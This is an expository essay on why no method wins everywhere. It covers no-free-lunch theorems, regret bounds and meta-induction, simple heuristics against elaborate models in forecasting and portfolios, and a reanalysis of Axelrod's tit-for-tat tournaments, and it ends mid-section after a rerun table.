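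He says that cases in which anti-cross-validation wins are hard to produce, but a small pack of cards provides one. Five red and five black cards are shuffled, and the first three turned over are red. One method predicts the more common colour so far, and the other predicts the rarer. Whichever of the three cards is held back, the first method correctly predicts red from the other two, so cross-validation chooses it. Anti-cross-validation chooses the second method, which predicts black and will be right on five of the seven remaining cards, where the first method will be wrong.

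Wolpert argues that scientists' confidence in ordinary cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down, though he doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation instead. Similarly, fresh test instances are informative about an unbeaten strategy because they resemble future instances, and anyone relying on them needs a reason to expect that resemblance.

Critics reply that no one faces a world in which all functions are equally likely. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, makes the reply more precise. Consider a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every combination of twenty yes-or-no features. A full list of its values takes 2^20 bits, or about a million. Because there are far fewer short programs than functions, fewer than one such function in 10^300 has a program at least 1,000 bits shorter than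 the full list. Almost all the functions in the uniform average therefore look like a series of coin tosses. The regularities that people study, such as the relation between a patient's symptoms and a diagnosis, are presumably among the rare exceptions. If simpler functions are more likely, a method that prefers simple explanations can do well in many fields without being tailored to each.

Wolpert replies that attempts to refute the theorem in this way just assume a particular distribution. He is right, and Kolmogorov complexity has two further drawbacks, since no program can compute it in general and it depends somewhat on the programming language. But an assumption can be broad and well supported. If most real problems share some regularity, one method may be the better choice for most of them, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt it. The theorem does rule out inferring that a method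 is better on most problems just because it won on one benchmark.

### What can be guaranteed without assumptions

A different approach is to aim only to do nearly as well as the best member of a pool of strategies. Regret is how much worse a strategy did over a sequence of rounds than the best single member of its pool. If the best of ten weather forecasters had a total loss of 100 over a season and a strategy for combining their forecasts had a loss of 120, the strategy's regret was 20. A bound on regret can hold for every possible sequence of events. A worst-case ratio proven for a particular algorithm can too, but it compares the algorithm with the best possible result rather than with a pool.

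The obvious strategy, copying whichever member has the best record so far, can fail badly. Suppose Ann always predicts rain, Bob always predicts dry weather, and the copier follows Ann when they are tied. The weather alternates, starting with a dry day. On day one the copier follows Ann and is wrong. Bob now leads, so on day two the copier follows Bob and is wrong again, because it rains. Ann and Bob are then tied, and the pattern repeats. After 1,000 days Ann and Bob have each been right 500 times, and the copier has never been right.

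The exponentially weighted forecaster avoids this by changing its allegiance gradually. With N members and T rounds, it works as follows.

1. Give every member a weight of 1.
2. In each round, forecast the weighted average of the members' forecasts.
3. Once the outcome is known, multiply each member's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is a number between 0 and 1 and η is a fixed learning rate.
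4. Use the new weights in the next round.

The loss must also be convex, which means that the loss of an average of several forecasts is never greater than the average of their losses. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is convex. In an example with ten members, 1,000 rounds and η = 0.136, six members forecast rain with certainty and four forecast no rain, so the combined forecast is 60%. If it rains, the four lose about 13% of their weight, and the next time the ten split in the same way, the combined forecast is 63%. A member that has made twenty more outright errors than another has about one fifteenth of the other's weight.

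The total weight provides a bound on the regret. Let L be the total loss of the best member and F the forecaster's own. At the end, the best member alone has a weight of e^(−ηL), so the total weight is at least that much. The total started at N, and each round multiplied it by the weighted average of e^(−η × loss). By an inequality due to Hoeffding, that average is at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the members' weighted average loss in the round. The forecaster's loss in the round is no greater than ℓ, because the loss is convex. Over all rounds, therefore,

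e^(−ηL) ≤ N × e^(−ηF + Tη²/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

F − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A high learning rate makes the first term small and a low one makes the second term small. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), at which the two terms are equal and

regret ≤ √((T ln N)/2).

For N = 10 and T = 1,000, the bound is √(1,000 × 2.303/2), or about 34. If the best member's total loss is 100, the forecaster's is at most 134, even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the weather. Increasing the pool to a million members raises the bound only to 83. For ten members and 100,000 rounds the bound is 339, but the bound on regret per round falls from 0.034 to 0.0034. In the pool of Ann and Bob, the forecaster would have stayed close to 50% throughout, and its total loss would have been about 509, compared with 500 for each of them.

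This rate requires knowing T in advance. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, gives a version whose learning rate declines over the rounds, with regret per round of at most 1.77 × √(ln N / T). For ten members and 1,000 rounds, total regret is at most 85.

Some decisions don't allow averaging. The packing firm, for example, must use either H1 or H2 on each order. It can choose between them at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. The same bound then applies to its expected loss, provided that the orders don't depend on its random choices. For every order, the firm also has to work out what its loss would have been under the rule it didn't use. If it sees only the loss from the rule it chose, it must keep trying both rules, and the bound is somewhat worse.

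All these guarantees are relative to the pool. Low regret against H1 and H2 does not help the packing firm find the cheaper H3. If every member of a pool is poor, the result is poor too. Suppose the best of ten forecasters has a loss of 480 in 1,000 rounds. The bound then allows the weighted forecaster a loss of 514, which is worse than the guaranteed loss of exactly 500 from saying 50% every time. Adding "always 50%" to the pool as an eleventh member would be a simple precaution.

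The forecaster's guarantee is also relative to the best single member of the pool, not the best way of switching between members. It therefore covers the combination of H1 and H2 only if that combination is in the pool.

### Schurz's case for meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks that regret bounds can help to solve the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Induction projects past patterns into the future. Justifying it by its past success is circular, because inferring future success from past success is itself an induction. Schurz repeats an old illustration in which someone who always expects patterns to reverse could argue that this policy will succeed from now on because it has failed so far.

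Hans Reichenbach tried to show in the 1940s that induction is at least the best policy available, whether or not it works. His argument fails because nobody can rule out in advance that some other method, such as clairvoyance, would do better. Schurz's remedy is to apply induction to methods instead of events. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, describes this as a refinement of Reichenbach's approach. A meta-inductivist weights all accessible methods, meaning those whose predictions and records she can see, by their past success. If a clairvoyant had the best record, the meta-inductivist would soon follow the clairvoyant. The regret bound guarantees that in the long run her success rate will be no worse than that of the best accessible method, and the proof assumes nothing about the future.

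Schurz then argues from methods back to events. Scientific induction has so far outperformed its accessible rivals, so meta-induction justifies relying on it now. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing levels metainduction and the problem of induction*, finds no convincing argument for this step. The example of Ann and Bob shows why it is difficult. Whenever one of them was ahead, that person was wrong about the next day's weather. The regret bound still held throughout, because it limits the total loss from following the weights. It does not imply that the current leader will do well next.

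Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, attacks the argument for methods as well. If all sequences of 1,000 wet and dry days are equally likely, a weighted forecaster has an expected loss of 500, like any other method. The regret bound still holds. The luckiest of ten members whose guesses are unrelated has an average loss of about 476, so the forecaster's average regret is about 24, within the bound of 34, and comes entirely from the winner's luck. Wolpert classifies regret bounds as head-to-head results, like the uneven margins between the search orders. Standard Bayesian decision theory ranks methods by their expected loss, so under it such results are no reason to prefer one method to another.

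He is less convincing when he introduces the subject with a strategy that copies the current leader. He calls it superior to always sticking with either of two options, but the copier who was wrong 1,000 times is a counterexample. Schurz (2023) notes in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that copying the leader is not universally optimal.

Schurz's main answer is that Wolpert's averages contain a hidden assumption. Counting all sequences equally means treating them as equally likely, and someone who believes that can never learn from experience. Wolpert had tried to avoid this objection by averaging over all probability distributions instead of all sequences. Schurz replies that this only makes the same uniform assumption about distributions. He is right by symmetry, since for two days of weather, averaging all distributions over the four possible sequences gives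 each sequence a probability of 1/4. But this result depends on including every distribution. If we average only over worlds in which each day has the same unknown chance of rain, two wet days have a probability of 1/3, and a wet Monday makes a wet Tuesday more likely.

The uniform assumption also assigns probability zero to the set of all infinite sequences in which meta-induction does better in the long run than the methods it dominates. Schurz objects that these are the only worlds in which an intelligent method has any chance, so excluding them from the start makes no sense. He concedes that the short run is harder, because the meta-inductivist has some regret, but considers this regret small compared with the benefit of doing well in regular worlds and avoiding large losses in irregular ones. The equality of averages also depends on how losses are measured. Under the Brier score, always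 forecasting 50% gives a loss of 0.25 per day, while confident guesses about a coin toss give an average loss of 0.5, so caution does better even if all sequences are equally likely.

Schurz replies to the example of anti-cross-validation that his guarantee covers only accessible methods, meaning those whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. If the perverse procedure is accessible and keeps winning, she will come to follow it.

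Wolpert and Schurz therefore agree on more of the mathematics than their tone suggests. In 1,000 rounds, the weighted forecaster can finish at most 34 behind any of its ten members, while a member that is always wrong can finish more than 900 behind the forecaster if another member is always right. A Bayesian who has a probability for every sequence will ignore this asymmetry and calculate the expected losses. Someone with no basis for such probabilities cannot do that calculation, but the limit on how far she can fall behind the best member gives her a good reason to use the forecaster.

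## Why do simple rules so often beat more elaborate methods?

Simple rules often win because they have few parameters to estimate from data. An elaborate method may be optimal when its parameters are known, but users usually have to estimate them, and in a small sample the estimation errors can reduce accuracy more than the extra detail improves it. A simple rule's advantage therefore depends on how much data the elaborate methods can use. In forecasting competitions, simple methods did at least as well as elaborate ones for about two decades, then fell behind methods trained on thousands of time series at once.

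### Bias and variance

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate a fund's average yearly return. The true average is 7%, and yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One method is to take the mean of the fund's past returns, which would be exactly right with unlimited data. Another is to guess 5% for every fund, whatever its past returns. With 25 years of data, the past mean has a typical error of 20/√25 = 4 points, while the fixed guess is off by 2.

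Statisticians explain such results by splitting a method's expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Across many samples of the same size from the same source, a method's bias is the difference between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance measures how much its predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the unpredictable part of the outcome, which affects every method equally. The past mean has no bias and a variance of 400/n after n years. The fixed guess has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so it does better until n reaches 100.

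Combining the past mean with the guess does better than using either alone. After 25 years, a weight of 20% on the mean and 80% on the guess gives an error, leaving out noise, of 0.2² × 16 + 0.8² × 4 = 3.2, compared with 16 for the mean and 4 for the guess. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love treat simple rules in general as extreme cases of Bayesian methods, with priors so strong that some of the data no longer count, and find that less extreme priors predict better. On this view, simple rules win because their rivals rely too heavily on the data, and giving weak evidence a small weight would be better still than ignoring it. Choosing the weight is difficult because the analyst needs some idea of how wrong the guess of 5% might be.

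More flexible methods usually have less bias and more variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, fitted polynomial curves to London's daily temperatures in 2000, using random samples of 30 observations. Higher-degree polynomials, which have more coefficients, fitted the samples more closely, but degree 4 predicted new observations best, and errors grew at higher degrees. In a second test, they used an artificial degree-3 curve as the true temperature pattern. Degree-2 polynomials predicted better than degree-10 polynomials, even though only the degree-10 polynomials can reproduce such a curve. The degree-10 curves had followed the noise in each sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

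### One cue against all of them

Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two objects has the higher value on some criterion, such as which of two cities has the higher rate of homelessness. It uses cues, which are facts coded 1 if they suggest a high value and 0 if they don't. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives on pairs where one object has a 1 and the other a 0. When the user has heard of both objects, the rule works as follows.

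1. Rank the cues by their validity in the cases already known.
2. Compare the two objects on the most valid cue.
3. If only one object has a 1, choose it and stop.
4. Otherwise, move to the next cue, and guess if no cues are left.

Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, illustrate the rule with data on homelessness in American cities. The cues in this extract run from most to least valid:

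| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low vacancy rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago does not, so take-the-best correctly chooses Los Angeles after one cue. Chicago and New Orleans tie on rent control, so the rule chooses Chicago based on the vacancy rate. Los Angeles and New York differ only on the sixth cue. The rule gets five of the six possible pairs right. Its one mistake is choosing New York over Chicago because of rent control.

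In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 data sets, with criteria that included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. The sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. For each test, they drew half of the objects at random, let every method learn from that half, and then had it judge pairs from the other half. The main rival was multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that best fits the known cases and adds up the results. They also tried tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each object without weighting them, and Minimalist, a version of take-the-best that checks the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, report the averages:

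| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but lost nine points on new ones, while take-the-best lost four. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall expecting their rule, take-the-best, to do slightly worse than regression. When they asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists typically guessed that take-the-best would be 5 to 10 points behind.

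Comparing methods that differ only in how they order the cues shows the effect of overfitting most directly. Martignon and Hoffrage compared ways of ordering nine cues to predict which of two German cities was larger. Of the 362,880 possible orders, they found the one that predicted best on half of the 83 cities. On the other half, that order did worse than ranking the cues by validity, which ignores how the cues depend on each other.

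The contest favored take-the-best more than its averages suggest. The table gives results with yes-or-no cues, so regression could not use the actual unemployment rate, only whether it was above the median. In *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group's Simple Heuristics*, a review of the book that contained the study, Collins reports that the two methods tied at 76% with numerical cues. He adds that only two of the data sets had more than 100 objects and many had between 10 and 30, a size that most hurts methods with many weights to estimate.

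Take-the-best did better on average than every other method in the original pool, but the pool also left out a better method. A Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on each other and took days of computing, later beat take-the-best by about three percentage points on the same 20 problems, so take-the-best was not optimal.

In 2003 Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and three other machine-learning methods on the German cities. Take-the-best matched or beat the others when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind when they learned from more. But the test included the cities used for training, which rewards a method for remembering them. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that when Brighton repeated the comparison and tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best led at every sample size.

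All these tests drew the known and new cases from the same source. Todd and Gigerenzer also expect simple rules to cope well when the environment changes, because the most important cues are likely to remain important. That is plausible, but splitting a data set at random cannot test it.

### When does one cue suffice?

A rule that stops at one cue loses nothing if the later cues could not have changed its answer. Suppose a linear rule gives four yes-or-no cues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of all the later ones, so the first cue that differs between two objects decides the choice. Martignon and Hoffrage call such weights noncompensatory, and they proved that a linear rule with these weights makes the same choices as take-the-best when take-the-best checks the cues in order of weight. If the best linear rule has noncompensatory weights and take-the-best uses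 that rule's cue order, no linear rule can do better than take-the-best.

A rule that matches the best linear rule is sometimes optimal. Katsikopoulos and Martignon (2006), in *Naïve heuristics for paired comparisons*, prove that when the cues are independent, given the objects' values on the criterion, a particular linear rule is the best of all rules. It is equivalent to multiplying the odds of the cues that favour each object and choosing the object with the larger product. Suppose three cues have validities of 90%, 75% and 60%, or odds of 9, 3 and 1.5 to 1. If the first cue favours one city and the other two favour its rival, the odds are 9 against 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, so the best rule chooses the first city, as does take-the-best. If the validities are 90%, 80% and 75%, the odds are 9 against 4 × 3 = 12, and take-the-best chooses the less likely city because it still follows the first cue.

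Real data sets rarely have noncompensatory weights. Gigerenzer and colleagues found them in four of the 20 data sets in the original contest. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek (2013) examined 51 data sets with up to 601 objects and 21 cues. With yes-or-no cues, an average of only 17% of the fitted linear rules had noncompensatory weights, but in most data sets almost none did.

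Yet the first cue to separate two objects usually gave the same answer as the whole linear rule. According to Şimşek, this is because the cues in most pairs do not conflict seriously. In the simplest case, one object is at least as good as the other on every cue. (This is also called dominance, but it is a relation between objects, not strategies.) A weaker condition, cumulative dominance, is much more common. Şimşek illustrates it with two piles of coins. One has 6 one-dollar, 4 fifty-cent and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other has 3, 5 and 1. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, but the first is ahead at every stage of a running count that starts with the most valuable coins: 6 to 3, then 10 to 8, then 12 to 9. Knowing only the order of the coins' values is therefore enough to tell that the first pile is worth more.

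These are the results for the median data set:

| | Numerical cues | Yes-or-no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with simple dominance | 16% | 54% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 62% | 89% |
| Pairs where the first differing cue agrees with the linear rule | 85% | 96% |
| One-cue rule's accuracy, relative to the linear rule's | 96% | 100% |

The counts of dominance include pairs that are equivalent on the cues. The medians obscure some large failures. In one data set with numerical cues, the one-cue rule was only about half as accurate as the linear rule. Şimşek also took the order and direction of the cues from the fitted linear rule, so the study shows that one cue can carry nearly all the useful information, but it did not test whether take-the-best would find the right cue by itself.

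Finding the right cue order is a separate problem. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a version that allows for dependence between cues when ranking them. In an artificial environment with independent cues and noncompensatory weights, take-the-best had no bias but still lost to the other version. Take-the-best won in a second environment, where the cues were strongly related. Variance explained almost all of the difference in both environments, so a rule can fit the structure of a problem perfectly and still lose because a rival learns more reliably from the same sample.

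Gigerenzer and his colleagues call the match between a rule and its environment "ecological rationality". The idea fits the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no method is better on all problems, and it leads to specific predictions. Take-the-best usually beats tallying when cues are scarce, that is, when there are at most log₂ N cues for N objects (six for the 83 German cities). Tallying has the advantage when cues are plentiful, because many weak cues together can outweigh a strong one that is wrong. Tallying also does well against regression when the criterion is hard to predict, the cues are correlated and there are at most ten objects per cue.

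### Dividing money equally

Investors face the same choice between estimating inputs and ignoring them. Harry Markowitz showed in the 1950s how to calculate the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given amount of risk. An investor who knows the true inputs cannot do better by that standard. But investors have to estimate the inputs, and 50 assets require 50 expected returns and 1,275 variances and covariances. The simplest alternative, the 1/N rule, puts an equal share of the money in each asset and requires no estimates.

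In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested 14 optimising models, including several designed to reduce estimation error, on seven datasets. They estimated each model's inputs from past returns and measured its results in the following period. No model consistently beat 1/N on Sharpe ratio, the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, or the amount of trading required. In simulations based on the US stock market, the optimising models needed about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets and about 6,000 months with 50. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's claim that an investor with fifty funds would have to wait about five hundred years, which Collins quotes in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, comes from the second figure.

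A simplified calculation shows why these periods are so long. Suppose the investor knows all the variances and covariances, has to estimate only the N expected returns from T months of data, and can keep some of the money in a safe asset. Her satisfaction is the expected return minus a penalty proportional to the variance. If she invests the best amount in a portfolio with Sharpe ratio S, her satisfaction is proportional to S². Estimating the returns reduces this, on average, to S² − N/T. The optimiser therefore beats equal division only if

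T > N/(S*² − S₁²),

where S* is the Sharpe ratio of the truly optimal portfolio and S₁ that of the equal one. If the monthly ratios are 0.15 and 0.12, the difference of their squares is 0.0081. The investor then needs about 3,100 months for 25 assets and 6,200 for 50, close to the simulated figures. With ten years of data on 50 assets, N/T is 0.42, about fifty times what she could gain from the optimal portfolio.

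Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, reply that the problem is poor inputs, not optimisation itself, an argument they restated in 2025. Expected returns estimated from short, recent samples are often implausible, such as a negative expected return on shares after a bad decade, and the optimised portfolio will reflect them. When they used longer samples, or simple but plausible assumptions about returns, the optimised portfolios usually beat equal division on later data.

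Their reply shows that optimisation is not useless. The formula even predicts their result for some investors. With ten assets and an optimal Sharpe ratio of 0.20 instead of 0.15, about 390 months (33 years) of data are enough. An investor who assumes the returns instead of estimating them avoids the N/T penalty and accepts any bias in the assumption. But this replaces the hardest part of the estimation with a simple rule, which supports DeMiguel and colleagues' view that estimation error was the problem.

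The reply is weaker as evidence that optimisers usually win in practice. The 14 models already included portfolios that minimise risk and ignore expected returns, and these did not consistently beat 1/N. Knowledge of how markets had performed by 2010 may also have influenced which assumptions looked plausible that year, and an investor in the tested years would not have had that knowledge.

Later work has not settled the matter. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, find that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising. But Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found that equal weighting is still hard to beat. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of data. Li, in *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, warns that results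 from a few data sets can mislead, and proposes judging each strategy by its combined performance on many.

Equal division also depends on an earlier decision about which funds to list. 1/N puts 90% of the money in bonds if the list has nine bond funds and one share fund, and 90% in shares if it has nine share funds and one bond fund. The rule estimates nothing, but whoever drew up the list may have used a good deal of knowledge to choose the funds.

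### How simple forecasting methods lost their lead

Spyros Makridakis has organised the M competitions, a series in which participants forecast data that the organisers hold back. The first, published in 1982, used 1,001 time series, such as a firm's monthly sales or a country's yearly output. The third, M3, published in 2000, used 3,003. Simple methods did well in both.

The standard simple method is exponential smoothing. It keeps an estimate of the current level of a series and updates it after each observation:

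new level = α × latest observation + (1 − α) × old level.

The new level is the forecast. A forecaster has to estimate little more than α, a number between 0 and 1, although many versions add a trend or a seasonal pattern. Theta, the most accurate method in M3, looked more complicated, but Hyndman and Billah showed in 2003 that it was equivalent to exponential smoothing with a constant drift. Theta's average error was 13.0%, against 13.5% for the average of three exponential smoothing methods. These percentages use sMAPE, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value, so a forecast of 110 for an actual value of 90 has an error of 20%.

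M4, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, only partly confirmed the old result. According to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020), all six pure machine-learning entries did worse than a benchmark that averaged three simple methods. But the winner, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. Its error was 11.4%, compared with 12.6% for the benchmark. *The M4 Competition*, the organisers' report, calls this the biggest surprise. It adds that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical approaches.

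The shift toward elaborate methods was complete by the M5 forecasting competition in 2020. Entrants forecast 42,840 series, made up of the daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores and various totals by product, store and state. The winning entry averaged forecasts from models built of decision trees, each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its error was 22% lower than that of the best simple benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing.

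| Competition | Series | Most accurate method | Reduction in error against a simple benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | Theta | 4% |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | Smoothing combined with a neural network | 9% |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840 | Average of decision-tree models | 22% |

The last figure uses a different measure of error, which gives more weight to products with higher sales, so only the direction of the trend is comparable.

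The main change was that the winners learned from many series at once. A neural network trained on only one series of 50 observations has far too many parameters to estimate and will overfit. If 1,000 similar series share the same parameters, the network has 50,000 observations to learn from, and the variance may fall to as little as a thousandth of what it was. Sharing parameters adds some bias, because the series are not identical. Smyl's hybrid limited this bias by estimating the level and seasonal pattern of each series separately and sharing only the network. Uber's *M4 Forecasting Competition* describes the hybrid as a mixture of hand-coded formulas and a black-box network.

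The M5 data suited shared learning even better than the M4 data, because the M5 series all came from one retailer and covered the same days, while M4 mixed series from many unrelated sources. M5 participants also received prices, holidays and other calendar events. These extra variables reduced a bias in simple methods: an exponential smoothing formula that uses only past sales cannot account for the effect of next week's price cut, however much data it has.

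Only 415 of the 5,507 teams in M5, or 7.5%, beat the simple benchmark, exponential smoothing. The winner's advantage over it was 53% for total sales but only 3% for individual products in individual stores, where sales are small and erratic. The winner also used a simple rule in its last step, giving equal weight to the six models it averaged for each series.

Since 2024 several companies have extended shared learning with time-series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM. These are neural networks trained on very large collections of series and then applied to new ones without further training. On fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks that Amazon researchers released in 2025, the best of these models ranked above exponential smoothing and other classical methods, and above a combination of classical methods. The ranking is an average over tasks, so a classical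 method can still be the better choice for a particular series. Old competition data is also less useful for judging the new models because some were trained on it. TimesFM's training data, for example, included M4 series.

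## What did tit for tat's two tournament wins show?

Tit for tat's two wins showed that it did well against the programs entered in those tournaments. It falls behind when the opponents change or when players occasionally make mistakes. Many readers were therefore wrong to take the wins as evidence that it was the best general way to play. In a round-robin tournament, where everyone plays everyone, each entry competes with the others and is also part of their test, so changing the entries changes both the competition and the test.

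### The game and the tournaments

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. In the iterated version, the same two players play many rounds, so each can respond to the other's earlier choices.

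No strategy is the best reply to every opponent. Against a player who always cooperates, the best strategy defects on every move, including the first. But some players cooperate only until the other side defects, and then defect forever. Against such a player, opening with a defection earns at most 5 + 199 = 204 points over 200 moves, while cooperating until the last move and then defecting earns 199 × 3 + 5 = 602. Nobody can tell the two opponents apart before the first move, so the best opening depends on how common each is.

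In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had written about the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs to play it. Each of the 14 entries played 200 moves against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and the highest total score won. The winner, tit for tat, was the simplest entry. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move. Axelrod published an analysis and held a second tournament with a field of 63, whose matches no longer had a known length. Tit for tat won again, even though the new entrants had seen the first results.

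Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to its being nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and clear, according to *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015). He also advised players not to be envious (trying to outscore their opponent) or too clever, according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024).

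### Winning without beating anyone

Tit for tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match. The players score differently only when one defects and the other cooperates, and the defector then gets 5 points more. The final difference in scores is therefore 5 times the difference in the number of defections. Tit for tat defects once for each of its opponent's defections, one move later, so it finishes level, or 5 points behind if the opponent defects on the last move.

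Tit for tat would have come last in the first tournament if programs had been ranked by matches won instead of points. A program by Johann Joss, twelfth on points, would have come first with 12 wins. (Rapoport and colleagues credit the 12 wins to Scott Feld's program, but by the scores in their table it won 10.) Rapoport and colleagues find almost no correlation (−0.10) between ranking by wins and ranking by points in that tournament, and a negative correlation (−0.45) in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs.

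They regard wins as an equally reasonable criterion, but this is hard to accept for a game in which both players can gain at once. Strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012 show why. These strategies impose a fixed linear relation on the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the opponent does. One of them, Extort-2, ensures that its own average exceeds 1 by twice as much as the opponent's does. Against a player who always cooperates, it averages 3.5 and the opponent 2.25. But tit for tat's long-run average always equals its opponent's, so when Extort-2 plays tit for tat, both average 1, the score for constant mutual defection. Two copies of Extort-2 also average 1 each. In a 19-strategy tournament in 2012, Extort-2 came second on wins and eighteenth on average score, according to *Overview of past Tournaments*, a page from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library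 of strategies for the game.

### Two entries decided the first ranking

Ranking by points also has a weakness: the order of two programs can depend entirely on how they fare against a third. The top eight programs in the first tournament were all nice. They cooperated throughout their games with each other and scored about 600, so their order depended on how they did against the other seven programs. Two of these, one by Jim Graaskamp and one by Leslie Downing, mattered so much that Axelrod called them "kingmakers". Tit for tat scored 597 against each. No other nice program scored more than 433 against Graaskamp's, and only one other scored more than 309 against Downing's.

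Removing an entry from a round robin removes its matches and changes nothing else. The scores that Rapoport and colleagues reprint are therefore enough to work out what would have happened without the kingmakers:

| Average points per match | Full field | Without Graaskamp | Without Downing | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 504 | 498 | 498 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 514 | 493 | 507 |
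| Nydegger | 486 | 490 | 509 | 515 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 489 | 498 | 511 |

If Graaskamp had not entered, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program would have won. Without Downing, Nydegger's would have won. If neither Graaskamp nor Downing had entered, tit for tat would have come last of the eight nice programs.

Rapoport and colleagues changed the tournament format. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and had the three group winners play a final. Tit for tat won 11.0% of these two-stage tournaments, compared with 30.0% for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and 24.8% for Stein and Rapoport's. It reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of cases, but won only about a quarter of those finals.

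The finalists were mostly nice, and against nice opponents the two programs that finished ahead of tit for tat had an advantage. Both cooperated until the last two moves and then defected. Against tit for tat this earned them 198 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 600 points and left it with 198 × 3 + 0 + 1 = 595. This requires knowing when the match will end, which players in the second tournament did not know. The gain is also very small. In a round robin of the eight nice programs, Stein and Rapoport's program totals 4,794 points and tit for tat 4,790. The regrouping is therefore weak evidence that these rivals play better, but it shows how easily first place could have gone to another good program.

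The winner may also depend on the payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit for tat would not have won if a lone defector gained 200 points and the victim lost 200, with only 1 point at stake otherwise. They did not run that tournament, but they cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

### Rerunning the second tournament

The code for the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran programs from the second survive. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) made the small changes needed to run them on modern computers and connected them to the Axelrod-Python library. They then played the tournament 25,000 times with new random numbers. They used Axelrod's match lengths of 63, 77, 151 and 308 moves, and inferred a fifth, 156, from the average he reported.

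Tit for tat won 63.2% of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, called k42r in the code, won 31.4%, and seven others shared the rest. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so there was more than a one-in-three chance that the same entries would have produced a different winner. K42r had come third in 1980. It plays much like tit for tat, but it can escape from mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it checks whether the opponent appears to be random or mostly defects, and if so, it switches to defecting.

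Most other programs moved by three places or fewer. Among the leaders, Danny Champion's program fell the furthest, from second to twelfth. Its code contained a counter that did not reset between matches. Knight and colleagues corrected the error but could not establish whether it had affected the original result.

They next added programs from a list of 209 that had not been in the original tournament, trying every combination of up to four:

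| Programs added | Tournaments | Won by tit for tat | Won by k42r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% |

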